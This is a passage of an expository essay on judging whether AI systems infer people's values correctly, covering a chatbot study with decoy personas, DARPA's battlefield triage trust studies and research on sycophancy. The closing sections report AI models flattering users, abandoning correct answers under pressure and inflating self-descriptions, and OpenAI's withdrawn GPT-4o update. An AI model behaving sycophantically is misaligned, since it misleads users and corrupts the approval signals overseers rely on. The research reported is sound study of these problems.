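Suppose two people both average 5.0 on the items about personal security. The first averages 4.2 across the whole questionnaire, so her corrected score for security is +0.8. The second averages 5.3, so his is −0.3. Security is one of her higher priorities and one of his lower ones. The corrected scores describe relative importance, so they can be compared with an inferred ranking.

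The questionnaire is a reasonable baseline because it does not depend on the chats and because, according to Epstein and colleagues, researchers gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries when they developed the 19-value theory. But it asks about values in general, not about a particular decision, and it relies on the kind of hypothetical answers that Liscio and colleagues distrust.

Its reliability varied across values in this sample. If three items measure the same value, people who rate one of them highly should tend to rate the others highly too. Cronbach's alpha measures this consistency and is close to 1 when answers are consistent and close to 0 when they are not. The median alpha across the 19 values was a respectable 0.72, but alpha was only 0.29 for tolerance and 0.18 for independence of thought. These figures are rough because the sample had only 20 people. Still, if people's own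 answers about tolerance are inconsistent, we should not expect an AI to predict them well.

### The topic graph

After the chats, each participant judged the AI's interpretation of their messages in a long video interview. They first saw a graph of the topics they had discussed, on average 110 per person. An LLM had placed each topic under one or more of six areas of life, such as work or leisure, and scored how positively the person had talked about it. Clicking on a topic brought up the relevant messages and the AI's reasoning.

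Participants gave an average rating of 3.95 out of 5 to the statement that the graph accurately represented their values. Several were struck by links between parts of their lives that they had not noticed while chatting. One said the graph let her see herself from outside her own head. Another compared it to the moon, which shows us only one side.

The rating is encouraging but hard to interpret. The graph's topics included cheap chicken recipes and an obsession with Taylor Swift, which are not values. Participants might have agreed with the statement because they recognised their own conversations. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI would base its impression of her on that one part of her life.

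The rating also had no baseline, because participants did not see a deliberately wrong graph. A harder test than showing them another person's graph would have been to keep their own topics and change how the AI described their feelings about those topics. Participants could easily have rejected another person's graph because it would include topics they had never discussed.

### Four personas, two of them decoys

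In the next part of the interview, the researchers did include wrong answers. They had an LLM answer five questions as if it were the participant. Two were the same for everyone, one about wealth and the responsibilities of the wealthy, and the other about whether a thriving society depends more on community bonds or individual freedom. The participant had written the other three as questions they would ask to decide whether someone would make a good friend. One participant wrote, "What does love mean to you?"

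For each question, participants saw four answers in random order and without labels, and rated how much each was like them from 1 to 6. The answers came from four personas:

- The *chat persona* drew on an AI-written profile of the participant and on memories from the chats.
- The *survey persona* had only the participant's 19 value scores from the questionnaire.
- The *opposite persona* reversed the chat persona's understanding of the participant. If the chats suggested that someone valued tradition, this persona dismissed it.
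- The *random persona* had made-up questionnaire scores and no information about the participant.

The opposite and random personas are deliberately wrong profiles that show whether people can tell a good account from a bad one. The opposite persona tests whether people reject a description that contradicts their values, and the random persona tests whether they accept any pleasant and sensible answer. Without these comparisons, a high rating for the chat persona might only show that participants were generous.

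The researchers converted the ratings to percentages, with 0% for an average rating of 1 and 100% for an average of 6:

| Persona | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Survey | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Opposite | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

These percentages are positions on a rating scale, not shares of correct answers. The chat persona's 77% corresponds to an average rating of about 4.8 out of 6. The overall column gives the three personal questions combined the same weight as each of the two shared questions. If all five questions counted equally, the opposite persona would score 31%, and the other scores would hardly change.

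The random persona, which knew nothing about the participants, scored 51% and got an average rating of about 3.6, above "a little like me". Some participants gave it middling scores because its answers were nice, or general enough to fit almost anyone. The chat persona scored 77%, but its 26-point lead over the random persona is therefore a better measure of what the AI had learned.

Participants clearly rejected the opposite persona on their own questions. They found it harder to reject on the question about community and freedom, where it scored only 5 points below the random persona. Many people care about both, so a defence of individual freedom need not sound wrong to someone who puts community first. One participant gave both the chat persona and the opposite persona the top rating on the same question, and explained that the two answers did not contradict each other.

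The ratings also mix values with style. Pilot tests had shown that people judged both at once, so the researchers asked participants to explain their ratings. The most common comments were about style. The chat persona imitated how a participant wrote, down to the filler words at the start of sentences, but the opposite persona could sound quite different. In one example, its answer about community and freedom began in stiff, formal prose, while the other three answers were chatty. A participant could have rejected it for its style without considering what it said about freedom.

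Style may also explain the chat persona's small lead over the survey persona. Participants praised the chat persona for using their own words and including personal details, such as a fear of heights. The survey persona was based on only 19 numbers and came within 4 points of the chat persona. With 20 participants, that gap is not good evidence that the chats revealed people's values better than the questionnaire did.

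### The value charts

For the last part of the interview, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each participant's chats and fill in the questionnaire on their behalf. They plotted the 19 scores on a radar chart, with one spoke per value, and did the same for the participant's own answers.

Participants then made three blind choices between pairs of charts. One pair was their own survey chart and its mirror image, in which a value that scored 2 points above the person's average scored 2 points below it. Another was the AI's chart and its mirror image. The last was the survey chart and the AI's chart. The results section gives no figures for the two mirror-image pairs. These figures matter because if some participants could not tell their own chart from its opposite, their choice between the survey and the AI would mean little.

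In the last comparison, 15 of the 20 participants (75%) preferred their own survey chart. A sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p among n people:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75, n = 20 and z = 1.96, this is (0.846 ± 0.213) / 1.192, or 53% to 89%. If these participants represent a wider population, its preference for the survey chart could be anywhere from close to an even split to nearly universal. The interval allows only for chance in who took part, not for bias in how the researchers recruited them.

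We should expect people to prefer a chart of their own answers, because they may partly recognise it. The five who preferred the AI's chart are more surprising, and their reasons are below.

The researchers also compared the AI's questionnaire answers directly with the participants' answers. The AI gave the same rating 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. After they combined the items into the 19 values, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58, which is moderate agreement.

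An AI can often come within one point on a six-point scale by chance. If the AI and the participant had both picked ratings at random, they would have matched exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. An AI that answered 4 to every item would have come within one point whenever the participant answered 3, 4 or 5. For independence of thought, the AI came within one point on 74.6% of the items, but its weighted kappa was 0.01, which is about chance level. This is probably because most participants rated these items highly and the AI did too, so it was usually close without being able to tell one person from another. Its kappa was much higher for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

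The AI's 63.6% is for its questionnaire answers and the 3.95 out of 5 is for the graph, so comparing them cannot show that participants were more satisfied than they should have been. The graph showed topics from the chats, and participants rated it as a whole. The questionnaire answers were numerical predictions about 19 values, including some that a participant had never discussed, and the researchers scored them against the survey. A participant could agree with the graph and disagree with many of the predictions without contradiction. The persona scores measure a third output, so they cannot replace either score. To find out whether satisfaction tracks accuracy, researchers would have to measure both for the same output.

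By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. The Wilson interval runs from 43% to 82%, so the result does not establish majority agreement beyond this sample. The statement is also about AI in general, and some participants may have agreed with it before the study began. Most importantly, agreeing with it does not mean that participants thought the AI had profiled their own values well. At least eight of the 13 must have preferred their survey chart to the AI's, since only five participants preferred the AI's.

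### When a person and the AI disagree

After the blind choices, participants could read the AI's answer to each of the 57 items and its reasons. Some of these reasons were plainly bad, and the participants could explain why. One participant had rated the importance of being wealthy at 5, while the AI gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab. He thought this inference was absurdly forced.

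Another participant had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The AI inferred that avoiding public shame was very important to her and answered 6. She answered 3 and explained that she did not really care what other people thought of her. A third participant made the general point that shame about yourself is different from concern for your reputation. An annotator who read the same messages might easily have agreed with the AI.

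In a more troubling case, one participant, a PhD student, had answered 5 to an item about wanting one's country to be secure and stable. The AI answered 2, explaining that he did not think about national security. Its only evidence was that the subject had never come up in his chats with Day. But when he read the explanation, he began to doubt his answer. "Wait, this one is really true", he said. "I just don't think about it."

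The researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output. Few people discuss national security with a friendly chatbot, so silence on the subject says little about how much they value it. If the researchers had asked him only after he read the explanation, he might have approved an inference that had no evidence behind it. Several other participants noticed the same pull in themselves. (A later section considers how common such mistaken approval is.)

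In other cases, the survey answer seems to have been wrong. One participant discovered that she had misread some of the leadership items, which the AI had interpreted correctly. Another realised he had misunderstood several questions. A Korean participant thought people from her country tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, and said that if she did the survey again she would give more opinionated answers, as the AI had. Another objected to the wording of the item about a "secure and stable" country, because agreeing with it might make her sound like a Republican.

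People may change their minds after reading the AI's fluent explanation because they have discovered an error in their original answer or because the AI has talked them out of a correct one. One clue to which happened is whether they can point to something specific, such as a word they misread. The PhD student could not, and accepted the AI's description of him. The order of events can also help. The participant who misread the leadership items and the one who avoided extreme answers had both preferred the AI's chart while it was unlabelled, before they read its reasons, so their preference is harder to attribute to persuasion.

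Some cases remain difficult even with these clues. One participant rated caring for nature a 5, and the AI gave it a 2. She thought the AI had a point, because she cared about nature a lot but did little to protect it. It is not obvious whether a value inference system should report how much she cares about nature or how much she does to protect it.

These cases show that neither self-report nor inference is a reliable standard for judging the other. Survey answers reflect misread questions, cultural habits and wishful thinking, while the AI's answers include guesses based on irrelevant details or on what people didn't say. When the two disagree, a researcher cannot assume that the AI is wrong, or take a person's change of mind as proof that it was right. But asking people about the disagreements made them informative. The match rates alone would not have revealed that the AI had treated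 a kebab as evidence about wealth.

Some of the same researchers return to these results in a follow-up, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), which describes value alignment as running in both directions. The AI describes the person, who accepts, revises or rejects the description and may come to see themselves differently. This account describes the interviews well, but it is based on the same 20 people and so is not independent confirmation.

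### How far the results reach

The VAPT participants were a convenience sample recruited through the researchers' personal and professional networks, so some may have wanted to be kind about the work. They came from a wide range of cultures, but all were in their twenties, with an average age of 23, and many were starting degrees or careers. Older people might have firmer views of their own values or tell a chatbot less. Nineteen of the 20 also took part in a companion study about whether Day had an agenda of its own, which could have made them more alert to what the AI was doing.

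The models date from 2025. A current model would probably infer more from the same messages, and might not treat a kebab as evidence of a person's values. It would probably also write more convincing explanations, so we cannot assume that better models will make people's approval more reliable.

Participants judged portraits of themselves in an interview, and no policy or decision depended on their approval. The study also dealt with one person at a time, so it doesn't show how to combine satisfaction across a group.

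The more recent study by Monteiro and colleagues is a partial check on these results. It used people's ordinary ChatGPT histories instead of chats made for research. Users rated 77.2% of the 215 inferences as accurate. They found another 10.2% both inaccurate and uncomfortable, usually because they did not recognise themselves in the description.

The 77.2% is a share of inferences, so its closeness to the chat persona's 77% is a coincidence. It does not estimate the system's overall accuracy, because users chose half of the inferences as ones that stood out, and the system chose the other half for being sensitive. There were no decoys, so we do not know how many false but plausible inferences users would have accepted. Some inferences concerned goals and character traits, but the system did not try to rank anyone's values.

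The study does add evidence about what people want to do with an inference once they have seen it. Users wanted to correct or remove the ones that were wrong. One wished she could tell the system that she had asked about something only once. Users were often content for the system to keep accurate inferences but wanted to limit who else could use them. A system that let people make such changes would also produce a correction rate, which neither study measured.

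Users' comfort also depended on how the inferences would be used. On a five-point scale, their comfort averaged 3.75 for the AI platform using inferences to improve their conversations, but only 2.34 for outside services using the same inferences to act on their behalf.

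## The case for trust and delegation as the test

Asking Amber whether she would let her software agent vote for her is a harder test than asking whether she is satisfied, because she could accept her profile and still refuse to delegate the vote. It is also more concrete, because she can look at the votes the agent would cast without having to judge an abstract description of her values.

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, applies this test to battlefield medicine in a programme called In the Moment. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains why. Engineers normally evaluate an AI system against answers that people agree are right, but Matt Turek, the programme's manager, pointed out that this is impossible when trusted experts disagree. For example, if there is one evacuation seat for two casualties, two experienced medics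 may choose differently because they weigh survival and quality of life differently, even if both assess the injuries correctly. Scoring an AI against one medic's choice would only show whether it agreed with that medic.

The programme took part of its solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers compare an algorithm's boundary with the spread of boundaries that experts draw. If the algorithm's boundaries fall within that spread over many trials, they count the algorithm as comparable to a human.

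Staying within the range of expert opinion is not enough for delegation. If half of all medics would give the seat to the first casualty and half to the second, either choice is within that range, but half of the medics would object to it. In the Moment therefore tries to match a system to one person's way of deciding, and tests whether that person is then more willing to delegate to it. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on medical triage, starts from the same premise about expert disagreement, and its title states the hoped-for conclusion.

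The same argument applies to value inference. If a system has misread someone's priorities, its decisions should look wrong to that person, who should then be less willing to delegate. *From Talk to Triage*, a perspective paper that extends the approach to other uses such as chatbots, recommends a more cautious version that assesses an AI's values and actions as well as people's trust in it.

### From a medic's choices to an alignment score

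The programme describes people by their *attributes*, which are tendencies that show up in difficult decisions. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four of them:

- *Merit focus* is how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, for example by treating a victim before the attacker.
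- *Affiliation focus* is how far someone prioritises patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- *Personal safety* is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- *Search or stay* is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Merit and personal safety resemble the values in earlier sections. The choice to search or stay looks more like a tactical habit, although it could reflect a concern for casualties nobody has found yet.

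To measure an attribute, researchers give people scenarios that force a choice between a high and a low level of it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a set of these scenarios, with labelled choices, for testing AI systems. If the target is high risk aversion, the AI should pick the choice labelled as highly risk-averse.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how one team in the programme turned people's answers into an alignment score. A medic who usually tries to save the most lives will not do so in every scenario. They therefore represent each attribute as a probability distribution, which keeps the variation that an average would hide. They do the same for the AI and compare the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

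JSD = ½ Σ P(x) log<sub>2</sub>[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log<sub>2</sub>[Q(x)/M(x)]

P is the person's distribution, Q is the AI's, and M is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, so a low divergence means high alignment.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a medic has two options and chooses to save more lives in 80% of scenarios. An AI that does so in 50% of scenarios has a divergence of 0.07 from her, and one that does so in only 20% has a divergence of 0.28. An AI that does so in 80% has a divergence of 0, a perfect score, but could still disagree with her in up to 40% of scenarios if it makes that choice in different ones. The score compares overall tendencies, while a medic deciding whether to delegate may care more about particular patients.

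### Showing people aligned and misaligned decisions

In McVay and colleagues' procedure, a medic first answers the assessment scenarios. The researchers then compare her profile with the targets available for the AI and select the most and least aligned ones. If she pays little attention to which unit a casualty belongs to, these might be a low and a high affiliation focus, respectively.

She then sees decisions from three systems. The aligned system follows the target closest to her profile, and the misaligned system follows the one furthest from it. The baseline system has no information about the attributes. She rates how much she trusts each decision-maker. In a *forced choice*, she also picks which of two decision-makers she would rather delegate to.

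The misaligned system plays a similar role to the opposite persona in the chatbot study, but it is a better comparison in one respect, because which system is misaligned depends on the participant. A system with a high affiliation focus is a poor match for this medic but may suit a colleague. If each system suits some participants and not others, a general liking for one system's decisions cannot easily explain why people trust the one that matches them. That explanation becomes more plausible if most participants have similar priorities, because the misaligned system will then usually be the same unpopular one.

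DARPA also planned to hide who or what had made each decision, so that general attitudes toward AI would not affect the answers. McVay and de Visser (2025) discuss their design choices and some alternatives in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*.

### The military results

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and analysed data from 64 of them. Most of the 75 were combat medics, and the others included nurses, paramedics and physician assistants. The aligned AI matched its targets significantly better than the baseline AI on all four attributes, so the systems differed as intended.

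People trusted a decision-maker more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 for single attributes (189 observations of 63 people) and .23 when the systems followed several attributes at once (256 observations of 64 people).

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Here, only about 5% of the variation in trust went along with variation in the alignment score. McVay and colleagues also give the slope, B, which is how much trust rises when alignment rises by one unit. It was 0.257 for single attributes and 0.289 for several.

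The p-values were .002 for single attributes and below .001 for several attributes. If alignment and trust were unrelated, a relationship at least as strong as the one for single attributes would appear by chance in only about two of every thousand studies. These p-values are good evidence that the relationship exists, but they do not measure how strong it is.

Alignment also predicted which system people preferred to delegate to, with an odds ratio of 2.75. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In this kind of model,

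log(odds of preferring a system) = a + B × alignment

where a is a constant. B was 1.01, and the odds ratio is e<sup>1.01</sup>, or 2.75. Each extra unit of alignment therefore multiplies the odds by 2.75. If someone had a 50% chance of preferring a system, one more unit would raise it to 73%. How big a difference one unit makes in practice depends on how the researchers scaled the alignment score, so we should not compare 2.75 directly with odds ratios from other studies.

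People chose the aligned system over the baseline in 85% of the forced choices. This is compatible with a correlation of .22, though it sounds much more impressive.

Suppose four medics rate their trust in the baseline system at 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and each rates the aligned system half a point higher. All four would choose the aligned system, so the choice rate is 100%. But if we pool the eight ratings and code the baseline as 0 and the aligned system as 1, the correlation between alignment and trust is only .22. Most of the variation comes from differences between the medics, some of whom are more trusting or rate more generously. A forced choice removes those differences because each medic compares the two systems directly. It also ignores the size of the preference, so a half-point difference counts as much as a three-point one.

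The 85% figure is therefore better evidence that people could tell the systems apart and preferred the one that matched them. The correlation is a better guide to how much of their trust is explained by alignment, which is not very much.

### An effect that depended on the scoring

The earlier studies by Cohn and colleagues make the effect look less robust. They tested two different attributes: how far a medic prioritises saving the most lives, and how far a medic prioritises patients who will have a good quality of life afterwards. Their first test of whether alignment predicts trust had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, and found no significant relationship for either attribute.

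Cohn and colleagues had reasons to suspect the method. Each participant answered about 12 scenarios per attribute, while preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. Some participants also seemed unsure how to apply their usual approach to the scenarios. In the next study, the researchers added scores for the severity of each patient's injuries and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. They also cut the scenarios to six per attribute, which makes it harder to estimate a profile. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but not for quality of life.

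They then changed how they calculated the profiles. The new method compares a person's answers with those of a larger group to estimate which level of the attribute would make those answers likely. When they rescored the same study this way, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

The new method may well be better, since fixed scores from experts can misrepresent how people decide. But Cohn and colleagues developed it after the quality-of-life result had disappointed them, and tested it on the same data. Researchers who try several reasonable scoring methods have a good chance of finding one that gives a significant result. The quality-of-life result needs to be tested on a new sample, and McVay and colleagues' study does not do this because it used other attributes. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) included both quality and quantity of life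 in trials with military medics in October 2025, but its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, does not give the results.

DARPA asked for an alignment score that would predict users' trust, which is sensible if the aim is to build systems that people will use. But if developers adjust a score until it predicts trust, they can no longer cite that trust as independent evidence that the score is right.

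### Civilians and explanations

In the Moment also funded a pilot study of people with no medical training. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 civilians, mostly through Reddit. Participants made triage decisions in four scenarios, then saw a decision-maker face similar ones. For example, a child with a good chance of recovery might appear in both versions but with a different injury, so that participants would not immediately recognise the dilemma. The study scored alignment as 1 if the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant and 0 if it made the opposite one.

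One group of participants could click a button to see an explanation of each decision, another saw the explanations automatically, and a third got none. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale.

Participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating when the decision-maker agreed with them (p = .02). For example, if 50% of participants would rate a decision-maker who disagreed with them above a given point on the trust scale, about 65% would give a rating above that point to one who agreed. In the larger Reddit sample, the correlation between alignment and trust was .153, weaker than in the military study.

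The evidence about explanations is less clear. Compared with the button, having no explanation gave an odds ratio of 0.64, which would lower that 50% to 39%. But the p-value was .10, so chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one study in ten if explanations had no effect. Showing explanations automatically made almost no difference compared with the button (0.94, p = .82).

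Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the greatest effect when participants agreed with the decision-maker, but their own estimates show a larger effect when participants disagreed. Both 1.87 and 0.64 come from a model in which the effects of alignment and explanations can depend on each other, so 0.64 applies only when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant. When it agreed, the odds ratio for having no explanation was about 0.90, almost no effect. The difference between 0.64 and 0.90 could easily be chance (p = .36), so the study gives no good reason to think that explanations work better in either case.

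The result for alignment is stronger, but some of it may come from what the questions asked. Besides asking about trustworthiness, Smith and colleagues asked participants whether the decision-maker was aligned with their own approach. People will say yes more often when the decision-maker has just made the same choice they did.

### Trust rated after every decision

An earlier study, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), measured trust while people worked with an AI and saw the consequences. Twenty-four students played a game in which they searched 40 sites for threats. At each site, an AI recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first, and the student made the final decision. The robot protected the searcher from harm but took time to deploy.

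Bhat and colleagues represent a person's values as the weights they give to health and time:

cost = health weight × harm + time weight × delay

In the simulations, meeting a threat without protection caused 10 units of harm, and deploying the robot caused 10 units of delay. Someone with a health weight of 0.7 and a time weight of 0.3 should deploy it whenever the chance of a threat is above 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Someone who weights both at 0.5 should not deploy it unless a threat is certain, and even then the weighted harm and delay are equal. Advice based on equal weights would therefore seem reckless to the person who puts more weight on health.

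Each student played the game three times, each time with a different version of the AI. One version did not learn the student's weights. Another learned them and used them to predict how the student would behave, but based its advice on its own fixed weights. The adaptive version adopted the student's weights as its own. After every site, the students reported their trust on a slider.

| Measure | No learning | Learning without adapting | Adaptive |
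|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The repeated ratings show that trust in the two versions that kept their own weights was lower at the end than on average, while trust in the adaptive version held up. A single rating could not have shown this. Both learning versions had inferred the student's values, but only one acted on them. Inferring those values did little for trust unless the advice changed as a result.

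The differences in team performance were not statistically significant, although the students thought they were doing better with the adaptive version. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a real improvement. But it found clearly more trust and no clear improvement in performance, even though the performance score used each student's own stated priorities.

In the simulations, misaligned values damaged trust mainly when threats were common. Even with shared values, trust was generally low when the simulated person and the AI were both extremely cautious, because the person judged the AI by what happened at each site and its precautions often turned out to be unnecessary. This result follows from a plausible assumption about how people form trust. Trust depends on more than similar values.

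### Similar values need not be good values

These experiments are fairly good evidence that similarity *causes* trust, because the researchers chose which decisions to show rather than only observing that people trust systems they agree with. Each person also responded to both similar and dissimilar decisions. This does not mean that the decisions people trusted were good.

A medic with a high affiliation focus may trust an AI that treats a lightly injured member of her own unit before a badly injured stranger, because she would have done the same. A medic with a low affiliation focus would trust an AI that treated the stranger first. Both systems would pass the test with the medic they matched, so we cannot tell from a pass which priority is better.

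DARPA could reply that this is the point of the programme, since it deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. That reply is reasonable when two patients have similar injuries and prospects. But experts who disagree about hard cases can still agree that some choices are unacceptable. If a medic and an AI would both leave a stranger to die in order to treat a colleague's sprained wrist, their perfect alignment does not make the choice acceptable. DARPA seems to accept that trust cannot settle such questions, because it made a separate part of the programme responsible for legal, moral and ethical expertise.

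Politics raises the same problem. *Artificial Ideologies* describes experiments on how sharing a person's ideology affects an AI's persuasiveness and the person's trust in it. If a shared ideology increases trust, people on opposite sides would trust different systems, and their trust would not show which system gave better advice.

A value inference system only has to describe a person's values accurately, whether or not they are admirable. The results of In the Moment are more encouraging for this purpose. People preferred the aligned system in 85% of forced choices, which they should not have done if the attribute profiles were meaningless. McVay and colleagues also found that the profiles predicted behaviour in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated casualties, so the profiles probably capture more than how someone answers written scenarios.

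A person may still trust an agent that is wrong about *why* they decide as they do. Suppose Amber opposes closing schools because she cares about fairness, but her agent attributes this to a love of freedom. If she saw only the agent's vote against closing schools, she would trust it. The mistake would become clear when the two values conflict. For example, the agent might vote in the name of freedom to let wealthier families pay for places in small private study groups, and Amber would be appalled. A trust test for value inference should therefore include cases where the most plausible accounts of a person's values lead to different decisions.

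An accurate account of someone's values is not enough to justify delegating to an agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the decision should also depend on how accurate the agent's beliefs are and what actions it can take.

### Choosing between two systems is not delegating

A more basic limitation of the forced choice is that participants have to choose one of the systems. In the example of the four medics, the least trusting one rated the baseline at 1 out of 5 and the aligned system at 1.5. Her choice of the aligned system would count towards the success rate, even though she would probably not trust either system with a patient. The 85% therefore measures which system people preferred, but not how many would have delegated if they could have kept the decision themselves.

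The aligned, baseline and misaligned decision-makers in McVay and colleagues' comparison were all AI systems. DARPA's original plan included decisions by a human triage professional as a control. If people had chosen the aligned AI about as often as the human, that would suggest they considered it a serious alternative.

These studies also differ from real delegation because they hid who made the decisions. Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a decision-maker was human or AI, and Dstl told participants only after the exercise that they had been dealing with AI. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the decisions, but a medic in the field would know that she was handing patients to a machine. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bigman and Gray, which found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine and the military. They also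 cite a 2022 study by Candrian and Scherer in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person. Telling people could therefore raise or lower their willingness to delegate, and a blinded study cannot measure that effect.

The participants also risked little, because no real patient depended on their choices and they did not have to live with what the system did next. If trust requires a person to perceive some risk, as Jacovi and Miller argue, a choice about fictional casualties may show whose judgement someone prefers without showing that they trust it. Realistic scenarios can make people take the choice more seriously, but they still put no real patient at risk.

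Bhat and colleagues' study shows that people can clearly prefer one AI system without being willing to hand decisions over to it. The students followed nearly nine in ten of the adaptive AI's recommendations and were significantly more willing to rely on it than on either of the other versions. Yet their average intention to rely on it was only 3.58 on a seven-point scale, and they kept the final decision throughout the game.

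## The objection that people can approve of a wrong inference

A sceptic could accept that people know things about their own values that no annotator does, and still doubt that their approval is good evidence that a system has inferred those values correctly. People can be satisfied with a system and trust it for reasons other than its accuracy. Amber might like her profile because it makes her sound principled, would fit almost anyone, or reads well. In each case, she would approve of it whether or not it was accurate.

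The problem gets worse when developers use people's approval to choose which version of a system to keep, because the version people like best may be the one that is best at pleasing them rather than at inferring their values. Nobody has a record of Amber's true values, so the mistake might never be discovered.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to see how such replies affect recipients.

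In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer in the wrong. They saw a reply that sided with either the writer or the readers. In one of these, participants rated the flattering reply 0.64 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, even though it contradicted the readers' consensus.

In the remaining experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic version rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality than the other group did. On a scale from 0 to 7, they also rated it 0.43 points higher for performance trust (whether it is capable and dependable) and 0.45 points higher for moral trust (whether it is honest and well-meaning). They were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point out of seven,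 and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet both groups called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

These differences are moderate, and the comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chats in an earlier preprint with the same title. They told the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The differences may reflect people's dislike of being condemned as much as their liking for flattery.

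In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026), participants gave an average trust rating of 5.49 to a balanced chatbot, 5.17 to one that reinforced their opinions and 4.56 to one that opposed them. Opposing participants' opinions clearly reduced their trust, but reinforcing those opinions did not increase trust above the level for the balanced chatbot.

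Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closer to comparing approval with accuracy. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter to different degrees, and the default version had no such instructions. They also tested all four on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer.

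| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Default | 59.6% | 4.41 | 4.26 |

The most sycophantic version gave the right answer only 8.7% of the time, but its ratings did not differ significantly from the default's. The ratings came from discussions of opinion, where participants had little chance to notice factual errors, so they did not knowingly prefer a less accurate assistant. This weakens the result as evidence against using approval as a measure. The accuracy-first version also lost more on respect than on satisfaction or trust, which suggests that some participants disliked its manner. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed tone and agreement together.

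A value profile can also flatter the person it describes, though none of these experiments asked people to approve a description of themselves. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that infers how people communicate at work from 90 days of their meetings and messages. On a five-point scale, the system rated the 20 participants an average of 1.69 points higher for preciseness than they had rated themselves. It also rated them less verbally aggressive.

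After seeing the evidence, some participants decided they had been too hard on themselves, and one wanted to "bump myself up". The approval alone does not show whether that participant corrected an overly modest answer or accepted a compliment. An unflattering profile would be a better test. If Amber's votes suggested she puts her own income before other people's safety, she might reject an accurate profile because she did not like it.

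### When approval becomes a target

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

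The checks before release also relied on approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence of quality and regretted it within a week, but because the update combined several changes, the episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up ratings.

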